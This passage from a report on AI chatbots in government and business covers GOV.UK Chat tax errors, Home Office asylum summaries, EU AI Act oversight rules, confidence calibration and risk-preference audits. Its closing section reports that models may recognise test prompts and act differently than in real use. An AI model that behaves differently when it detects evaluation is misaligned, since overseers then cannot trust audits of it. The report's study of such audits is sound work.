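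The rule does not help when the guidance exists but the chatbot has too little information about the user. The Low Incomes Tax Reform Group tested the chatbot in May and gives an example in *The new GOV.UK chatbot* (2026). When asked whether someone with a £33,000 pension would have to pay back a winter fuel payment, the chatbot began with a plain "No". The £35,000 limit applies to total taxable income, so another £2,500 from savings or rent could change the answer. The chatbot did advise checking the limit, but only later in its reply.

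It also said that giving a house to a sister would not incur capital gains tax, although such a gift can be taxable. Think Digital Partners' *GOV.UK gets conversational as government launches AI chatbot* (2026) reports that the tax expert Dan Neidle found similar errors, including wrong income limits for tax-free childcare. LITRG suspects that accuracy on tax questions is below 90%, but its sample was small.

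The government leaves it to users to catch these errors. In its record's section on human review, DSIT says only that users can see the source pages and are encouraged to check them. The Government Digital Service's *GOV.UK Chat launches* (2026) says the chatbot does not attempt to give advice. But someone who asks whether they have to repay money and is told "No" will probably treat the answer as advice.

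### AI summaries in asylum cases

The Home Office, which decides UK asylum claims, uses a tool based on GPT-4o to summarise interviews with applicants. In a pilot, 9% of the summaries were inaccurate or incomplete, yet only 23% of caseworkers said they were not fully confident in the tool. These figures come from *The Use of ChatGPT in Asylum Decisions* (October 2026), which draws on ministers' answers and freedom of information requests. Its publisher, Open Rights Group, campaigns against using AI in immigration decisions.

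The group also reports that the error rate was higher in later spot checks than in the pilot, and that Home Office experts checked only 0.3% of the summaries produced between April and July. At the pilot's error rate, about 90 of every 1,000 summaries would be faulty. At that rate of checking, experts would review three of them and, on average, find fewer than one faulty summary. Caseworkers may catch others by comparing the summary with the interview transcript, but doing that every time would use up much of the time the tool is meant to save.

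An omission is especially hard to notice, because a summary can read well without the fact that would have decided the case. The applicant might spot it, but Open Rights Group says applicants are not told when the Home Office has used AI to summarise their case.

### Has anyone measured caution in official decisions?

No published study appears to have measured whether chatbots make real decisions about benefits, permits or medical triage more cautious or more averse to unknown odds. The closest evidence comes from invented situations, such as the subway vignette by Mikaelson and colleagues and the simulated triage task by Sun and colleagues. In both studies, some models were more cautious than others.

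The vignettes stated the odds, which officials rarely know. The tests of ambiguity aversion used urns or short stories, and none involved an official decision, so it would be speculation to claim that AI makes governments avoid options with unknown odds.

GOV.UK Chat leaves 12% of questions unanswered largely because of how its developers designed it, so its refusal rate is weak evidence of the underlying model's attitude to risk.

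Excessive caution would also be hard to find in official records. Someone who is wrongly refused a benefit can appeal, which creates a record. But if a chatbot wrongly tells a parent that they earn too much for childcare support, the parent may never apply, so there is no decision to appeal.

### Why the stakes differ from business

A citizen usually has only one office to apply to, so one system's mistake can shut them out completely. A customer who gets a bad answer from one bank can try another, but they could be shut out in the same way if every lender used the same model.

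Officials also often have to give reasons that the person affected can challenge. A company may decline an investment because it dislikes uncertainty, but an official who refuses a permit normally has to point to a rule and to facts. If those facts came from a chatbot, the official has to be able to show their source, not just give a plausible explanation. West Midlands Police could not do this for the West Ham match.

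Nor is it always safe to decline to answer or to pass a case to someone else. A person who is waiting for a benefit may fall behind on rent, and a patient may get worse. Suppose a right answer is worth 1 point, a wrong one costs 3, and a referral costs c because of the delay. If the chance of being right is p, answering is better than referring when:

p − 3(1 − p) > −c, or p > (3 − c) / 4

If referral carries no penalty, the chatbot should answer only when it is more than 75% likely to be right. If the delay carries a 1-point penalty, the threshold falls to 50%, so a system that ignores delay will refer too many people. The threshold should also differ between services, since a wrong answer about a passport photo does much less harm than one about asylum. An overconfident system will answer too often at any threshold, because it overestimates its chance of being right.

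### What the law asks of human overseers

The European Union's AI Act, passed in 2024, describes automation bias as a possible tendency to rely automatically, or too much, on a system's output. It requires developers to design high-risk systems so that the people overseeing them can stay aware of this tendency, interpret the output correctly, and override it or stop the system. Organisations that use these systems must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

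High-risk uses under the EU AI Act include deciding who is eligible for public benefits, examining asylum applications and prioritising emergency patients. But the Act exempts some systems that only do narrow or preparatory tasks, so developers may argue about whether a tool that only summarises interviews counts as high-risk.

The Act originally set 2 August 2026 as the start date for these duties. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying them, until December 2027 at the latest for uses such as benefits and asylum. Public bodies should check the current text of the law before relying on the original date.

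The cases in Birmingham, Australia and New York happened outside the EU. Even within the EU, the duties for high-risk systems would probably not have applied to a web search, a consultant's report or a chatbot that explains business rules. Knowing about automation bias may also not be enough to prevent it. In the experiments by Marcoccia and colleagues, people kept following a chatbot's wrong answers even when each mistake cost them money.

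In the UK, general laws on data protection and equality apply to the AI tools that public bodies use. Lawyers hired by the campaign group Open Rights Group concluded that the Home Office's use of its asylum tools is likely to be unlawful, partly because the department has not followed the government's guidance on AI. They also warned that it may be breaching data protection law if applicants cannot correct errors in their summaries. Their legal opinion does not have the force of a court ruling.

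Professional rules can also hold individuals responsible for relying on AI too readily. In the Maccabi case, the IOPC is investigating the staff member over the unchecked AI searches, a senior officer for allegedly failing to make sure the report was accurate, and Guildford for allegedly failing to scrutinise it.

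## How can a user or developer measure and correct these tendencies?

A user can get a rough warning of errors by asking a chatbot for the probability that its answer is correct, but correcting its overconfidence takes a record of past answers or further training. An instruction in the prompt can make a model bolder or more cautious, but rarely produces exactly the attitude the user wants. An organisation can measure these tendencies with a small audit based on its own decisions. The audit will probably be better at predicting the advice a model gives than the actions it takes on its own.

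### Asking for a probability

The easiest remedy is to ask the chatbot how likely its answer is to be right, then check the answers with low stated confidence. In *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models*, Meyer, Rossi and colleagues (2026) tested this on 100 trivia questions. They calculated how often a randomly chosen right answer had a higher stated confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. This score is 50% if the stated confidence is random and 100% if it is higher for every right answer than for any wrong one. DeepSeek Flash scored 96% and Claude Sonnet 5 scored 94%, but they made only nine and eight errors respectively, so the scores are imprecise.

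Stated confidence is much less useful on harder questions. *Pinocchio* (Hayes, Pal and colleagues, 2026) collected answers from seven models, including GPT-5.6 and Claude Opus 5, on 20 tests chosen partly because strong models often fail them. The ranking score was only 61%.

The wording of the request also affects how much confidence a model states. When Meyer and colleagues reworded their question about the same answers, the stated confidence moved by 4 to 8 points on average. Between 4% and 9% of the answers crossed an 80% cut-off, so a firm that checked everything below 80% would have treated them differently. *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models* (2026) reports a correlation of only 0.126 between the confidence figures from two ways of asking. Users should therefore keep to one wording, preferably one that presents the answer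 as the user's own, because that reduces overconfidence.

Long answers need a confidence score for each claim, and even then false claims can score high. Meyer and colleagues had DeepSeek Flash write 100 biographical claims. Its average confidence was 92% in the claims that Wikipedia supported and 83% in the five that Wikipedia contradicted.

### Comparing repeated answers

A user can also ask the same question several times in new conversations and see whether the answers agree. Guesses tend to vary, so disagreement is a sign that the model may be guessing. But a model that has learned something false may repeat it every time. Meyer and colleagues collected three more answers to each trivia question, and all three repeated the original mistake for four of DeepSeek's nine errors and two of Sonnet's eight. Agreement alone had a ranking score of about 77% for DeepSeek and 79% for Sonnet, well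 below the scores for stated confidence.

Agreement is more useful in combination with stated confidence. Del, Kängsepp and colleagues (2026), in *How Uncertainty Estimation Scales with Sampling in Reasoning Models*, tested this on three open reasoning models. For the most common answer, they calculated:

score = ½ × share of replies that give this answer + ½ × their average stated confidence

Suppose a model answers the same question twice, with 90% confidence each time. If the answers match, the score is 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.95. If they differ, each makes up half of the replies, so the score falls to 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.70. The table shows the average ranking scores.

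| Subject | Confidence, one reply | Confidence, eight replies | Agreement, eight replies | Combined, two replies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 71% | 81% | 79% | 84% |
| Science, engineering and economics | 74% | 78% | 76% | 80% |
| Humanities, law and business | 69% | 73% | 71% | 75% |

Judging two replies by both signals worked better than judging eight by either signal alone. The gain was smaller outside mathematics, and the combined score for law was only 65%. Meyer and colleagues found no reliable benefit from a similar average, though they had too few errors to rule one out. The combined score can show which answers to check first, but it isn't a probability, so an answer that scores 0.95 may be right much less than 95% of the time.

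### Recalibrating against past answers

An organisation that records a chatbot's answers and later checks them can correct its stated confidence. Suppose the chatbot gave 100 answers with 90% confidence and 70 were right. The organisation can then treat a stated confidence of 90% as 70%, which lowers the average Brier score on these answers from 0.25 to 0.21.

Correcting a model's stated confidence can change a decision. If a wrong answer does three times as much harm as a right one does good, an organisation should use an answer only when it is more than 75% likely to be right. If the model states 90% confidence but is right only 70% of the time when it does so, the organisation should pass the question to a person.

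The record has to be long enough to show whether the chatbot is overconfident. If it gets 70 out of 100 answers right, its true rate could plausibly be between 61% and 79%. If it gets 14 out of 20 right, the range is roughly 50% to 90%, which is too wide to tell. The marking also has to be accurate, because a right answer marked wrong looks like overconfidence. Meyer and colleagues found that automatic marking had rejected seven correct answers, a large number compared with the 17 real errors.

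Correcting each level of confidence separately can go wrong when there are few answers at that level. In one of four tests on small models, *Wired for Overconfidence* (2026) found that this approach raised the calibration error from 17.6 to 23.2 points. Platt scaling, which fits one curve to all the answers, brought the error below 4 points in all four tests. If p is the stated probability and p′ the corrected one, the curve is:

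ln(p′ / (1 − p′)) = a × ln(p / (1 − p)) + b

The values of a and b come from the record. With a = 0.5 and b = −0.25, for example, a stated 90% becomes a corrected 70%, and a stated 60% becomes 49%. Isotonic regression is more flexible. It fits a step function and requires only that the corrected figure never falls as the stated one rises.

Hayes and colleagues applied both methods to their 1,953 test answers. They also trained a separate program, Pinocchio, to read a question and a model's answer and estimate the chance that the answer is right.

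| Source of the probability | Ranking score | Calibration error (points) | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence | 61% | 29.9 | 0.326 |
| Stated confidence after Platt scaling | 61% | 3.4 | 0.232 |
| Stated confidence after isotonic regression | 64% | 0.9 | 0.231 |
| Pinocchio | 86% | 10.7 | 0.164 |

Recalibration removed nearly all of the average error but hardly helped to tell right answers from wrong ones. The corrected Brier scores are only a little better than the 0.25 a model would get by always reporting 50%. Platt scaling can't improve the ranking of answers by confidence when its slope is positive, because a higher stated confidence always becomes a higher corrected confidence. The slope was positive for all 22 combinations of model and task in *Provable Limits and Certified Deferral for Verbalized Uncertainty in Small Language Models* (2026).

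In an extreme case from *Aligning Language Models with Selective Prediction* (2026), a similar correction narrowed the range of one model's confidence on medical questions from 50–100% to 50–62%. The corrected figures match the model's accuracy more closely, but a hospital that wanted to check the least reliable fifth of the answers would still pick the same ones.

Pinocchio ranked answers much better because it reads the answer itself. Removing words such as "maybe" from every answer barely changed its ranking score, so it was not simply reacting to tone. But its score fell from 86% to 81% without labels that named the test and the model, and an organisation's own questions would have no test label.

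A correction made for one model may not work for another. Hayes and colleagues tested Pinocchio on four open models that were not in its training data, and its calibration error was between 21 and 30 points. Recalibrating it on 100 marked answers from each model reduced the error to between 5 and 8 points. An organisation that changes models should expect to mark about 100 new answers.

### Training with a better reward

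Developers can also change what they reward during training. The usual reward is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, whatever the model's confidence. In *Beyond Binary Rewards*, Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025) had a model state a confidence q with each answer and subtracted the Brier score from the usual reward. A right answer then gets 1 − (1 − q)² and a wrong one gets −q².

If the answer has a chance p of being right, the average reward works out to:

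p² − (q − p)²

As with the Brier score alone, the model maximizes its expected reward by reporting q = p. The expected reward is then p², which is highest when the model chooses the answer most likely to be right. Rewarding calibration alone would not have this effect, because a model could give an obviously wrong answer, report 0% confidence, and get a perfect Brier score.

The researchers trained Qwen2.5 7B on questions that require facts from two paragraphs, and removed one or both of those paragraphs from many questions. They then tested the model on similar questions and on six unfamiliar question sets on subjects such as trivia, science and mathematics.

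| Training of Qwen2.5 7B | Accuracy on similar questions | Calibration error on similar questions (points) | Calibration error on unfamiliar questions (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None beyond the base model | 39.7% | 53 | 40 |
| Usual reward | 63.0% | 37 | 46 |
| Usual reward, with a prompt to analyse its uncertainty | 62.3% | 34 | 39 |
| Reward with the Brier score | 62.1% | 3 | 21 |

The new reward almost eliminated miscalibration on similar questions but lowered accuracy by about one point. Asking the model to think about its uncertainty, which any user can do, helped much less. But a 21-point calibration error on unfamiliar questions is still large, and the model sometimes gave high confidence to several contradictory answers.

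One reason is that a model can only learn from confidence figures it states, and most models rarely state low ones. Wang and colleagues, who identified this problem, propose a remedy called CalibSFT. Before the reinforcement learning, they have the model answer each question 50 times, then train it on examples with new confidence figures attached. A right answer gets a figure halfway between the model's success rate on that question and 100%, and a wrong answer gets one halfway between the success rate and 0%. If the model succeeds in 30 of 50 attempts, its right answers get 80% and its wrong ones 30%, so the average over all 50 is 60%, which matches its success rate. They also balance the examples so that the model sees low figures as often as high ones.

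With this preparation, the reward designed by Damani and colleagues produced an average calibration error of 8.6 points instead of 14.5 on mathematics questions, and 18.2 instead of 31.2 on other subjects. Accuracy rose slightly. Both studies used models with at most about 8 billion parameters, so the gains may differ for leading chatbots. Users of a commercial chatbot can't apply the method themselves.

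### Stating the objective and the attitude to risk

The easiest way for users to correct a model's attitude to risk is to tell it what they want. In *Risk Profiling and Modulation for LLMs*, Wang, Li and Chen (2025) gave six small open models a 13-question survey that financial planners use to measure risk tolerance. One question offers a choice between $1,000 in cash and gambles such as a 5% chance of $100,000. The lowest possible score is 13, and higher scores mean more appetite for risk. The table shows results for three of the models.

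| | Neutral prompt | Prompt to be bold | Prompt to be cautious |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 25.6 | 42.2 | 14.7 |
| Qwen2.5 7B Instruct | 22.7 | 44.6 | 15.9 |
| Qwen2.5 Math 7B | 27.8 | 33.3 | 25.0 |

The two general assistants followed the instruction to be cautious but went almost to the extreme. A client who is slightly more cautious than average would get advice suited to someone who avoids nearly all risk. The mathematical model hardly responded to the instruction. Showing the models up to 40 choices made by someone with a particular attitude to risk did not bring their own choices any closer to that attitude.

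Describing the situation in figures may work better than using words such as "cautious". For a pension fund, the prompt could state the return the fund needs, the loss it can bear and the number of years it has. The user can also ask for each option's average result, worst result and chance of missing the target, then choose without asking for a recommendation. The survey experiment did not test such prompts, but they leave the model less to guess about what the user wants.

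Showing all the options together brought the older GPT models closer to neutral, and it can affect other models too. Mikaelson and colleagues asked Claude Opus 5 about their 20-token gamble with all the sure amounts in one conversation, and also with each amount in a separate conversation. Its switching point differed by about 1.5 tokens between the two formats, and by about 1 token when the order of the options changed. GPT-5.6 Sol, Gemini 3.8 Flash and Grok 4.6 showed no difference in either case. A user can check for this by listing the options together, then repeating the question in a new conversation with the order reversed.

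### Fine-tuning a model's attitude to risk

Fine-tuning, which is further training on examples, can set a model's attitude more precisely. Wang, Li and Chen chose a utility function, used it to pick one of two options in each of many lotteries, and trained their models to make the same choices. The more successful method, direct preference optimization (DPO), shows a model both options and trains it to be more likely to give the chosen one and less likely to give the rejected one.

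After DPO training for logarithmic utility, Llama 3.1 8B Instruct made the target choice in 92% of new lotteries. The highest possible figure was about 94%, because the target choices included some randomness. When trained only on the chosen options, the model reached 83%. With four options instead of two, the DPO-trained model still made the target choice 78% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing and a maximum of 86%.

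After training to seek risk in lotteries, a model gave clearly more risk-seeking answers to a questionnaire's financial questions, but its answers about health, ethics, leisure and social life changed less. A hospital therefore could not assume that a model trained on financial choices would show the same attitude to risk when recommending treatments.

Training a model to adapt to each user is harder. Liu, Yang and Tam (2025), in *Evaluating and Aligning Human Economic Risk Preferences in LLMs*, trained two small models with DPO on 400 descriptions of invented people, pairing each with statements that did or did not match the person's supposed attitude to risk. They then measured the choices the models made on behalf of new invented people.

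Most of the changes were in the intended direction, but some were tiny. For characters who avoid risk with both gains and losses, Llama 3 8B's weight on losses, λ, rose from 0.32 to 0.55, still far below the typical human value of about 2. The exponent α, which describes attitudes to gains and is below 1 for a risk-averse chooser, fell only from 1.220 to 1.212. With either exponent, a chooser who doesn't distort the odds would want about 11.3 tokens to give up the 20-token gamble, which is risk seeking. The training did not measurably harm the models' general knowledge.

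The training data is also a problem, because the researchers had a model guess each person's attitude to risk. Llama 3 8B labelled 94.5% of the women risk averse but only 24.5% of the men. Surveys find that women are more cautious on average, but by a far smaller margin. An adviser trained on these labels could steer a woman who is willing to take risks towards low-return investments because of her sex, so it is safer to ask clients about their attitude to risk than to infer it.

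### A small audit

An organisation can find out how a model will handle the organisation's decisions by turning about ten typical ones into test questions. It can't learn this from published tests, because a model's attitudes vary with the subject and the wording.

A wholesaler could measure a model's risk premium by asking it to choose between two supply contracts. One saves a fixed amount, and the other has a 50% chance of saving £100,000 and otherwise saves nothing, for an average saving of £50,000. The wholesaler varies the fixed saving from £30,000 to £55,000 in steps of £5,000. If the model chooses each contract half the time when the fixed saving is £40,000, its risk premium is −20%.

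With six amounts, three wordings, both orders of the options and ten repetitions, each decision needs 6 × 3 × 2 × 10 = 360 replies. Ten decisions need 3,600, which a short program can collect. At each amount, the wholesaler would have 30 replies for each order. A difference of less than about 25 percentage points between the two orders could easily be due to chance. More repetitions would narrow that margin, but adding decisions is usually more useful, because even a thousand replies about one contract are weak evidence of how the model would treat another.

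The audit should cover these points:

| What to vary | What it can reveal |
|---|---|
| Fixed amount | How much the model would give up for certainty |
| Wording and order of the options | Whether irrelevant details change the advice |
| Options together or in separate conversations | Whether the model needs to see the alternatives |
| Known or unknown odds | Ambiguity aversion |
| One decision or several in a row | Whether the model takes bigger risks after losses |

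To test how a model handles unknown odds, the organisation can adapt the urn test by Kuzmics and colleagues. Suppose one of two technical standards will become law and nobody knows which. The model can prepare for standard A, prepare for standard B, or take a contract with a known 49% chance of success, and success is worth the same in each case. A model that regularly takes the contract is ambiguity averse. The organisation can then lower the 49% step by step to measure how strong the aversion is.

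To measure overconfidence, the organisation can add about 100 factual questions from its own work, with staff-checked answers, and should ask them in every language its staff use. On an exam in African languages, *Equal Difficulty, Unequal Confidence* (2026) found an average calibration error of 56 points for stated confidence and 43 points for token probabilities. In English, the two methods were about equally accurate.

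The organisation should count refusals separately, because treating them as cautious choices would distort the results. It should also save the prompts, settings and exact model version, and keep the questions private. It should repeat the audit whenever the model changes, since a newer version isn't always closer to neutral.

### Do a model's answers predict its actions?

An audit of this kind records what a model chooses when asked. Firms increasingly use models as agents to carry out multi-step tasks, and an agent may not act on the preferences it states. Slama, Souly and colleagues tested this at the UK AI Security Institute in *When Do LLM Preferences Predict Downstream Behavior?* (2026). They had five leading models choose between 72 possible donation recipients, two at a time, to establish each model's preferences.

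When a simulated user asked where to donate, the models' recommendations correlated with their preferences at 0.94 to 0.98. The models also refused more often when the question involved recipients they preferred less. This is another reason to count refusals in an audit, since they can reflect a preference that the model's answers don't show.

The preferences predicted performance much less well. The researchers told the models that correct answers to reading questions would earn money for a particular recipient. Two models did slightly better for recipients they preferred, one did slightly worse, and two showed no clear difference. For one of the models that did better, accuracy rose only from 88.9% to 89.5%. On agentic tasks, such as computer security challenges, the researchers found no effect, but they ran too few trials to detect a small one.

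Other results are mixed:

- *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) describes a gap between preferences and behaviour in seven models, although their stated choices were so consistent that a single ranking predicted 94% of new ones.
- *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) used models' answers to direct questions to predict their choices in the final round of strategic games. The predictions missed most consistently on how much money the models would earn for themselves.
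- *Value Leakage* (2026) found that models' persistence in an agent task did depend on who would receive a donation.

These experiments tested what models value, not how they handle risk, so they are only indirect evidence of how well the audit would work. They suggest it should work reasonably well for a chatbot that recommends a contract. But for an agent that negotiates and signs contracts itself, the wholesaler would need to test the whole task, for example in a simulation with invented suppliers. Mikaelson and colleagues also warn that choices between lotteries may not predict how an agent behaves.

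Models can also sometimes detect when they are being tested. Slama and colleagues acknowledge that their models may have recognised the prompts as research, and that the effect on the results is unclear. A choice between £40,000 and a coin toss for £100,000 looks like a test, so a model might calculate more carefully there than in a long email thread about suppliers.

An organisation can reduce this risk by writing its audit questions the way its staff normally write requests, attaching the usual documents and not mentioning a test. It can also compare the audit results with records of real use. If the model recommends the fixed contract in 40% of the audit questions but in 80% of similar requests from staff, the audit is a poor guide to the model's everyday advice, and the organisation should rely on the records.
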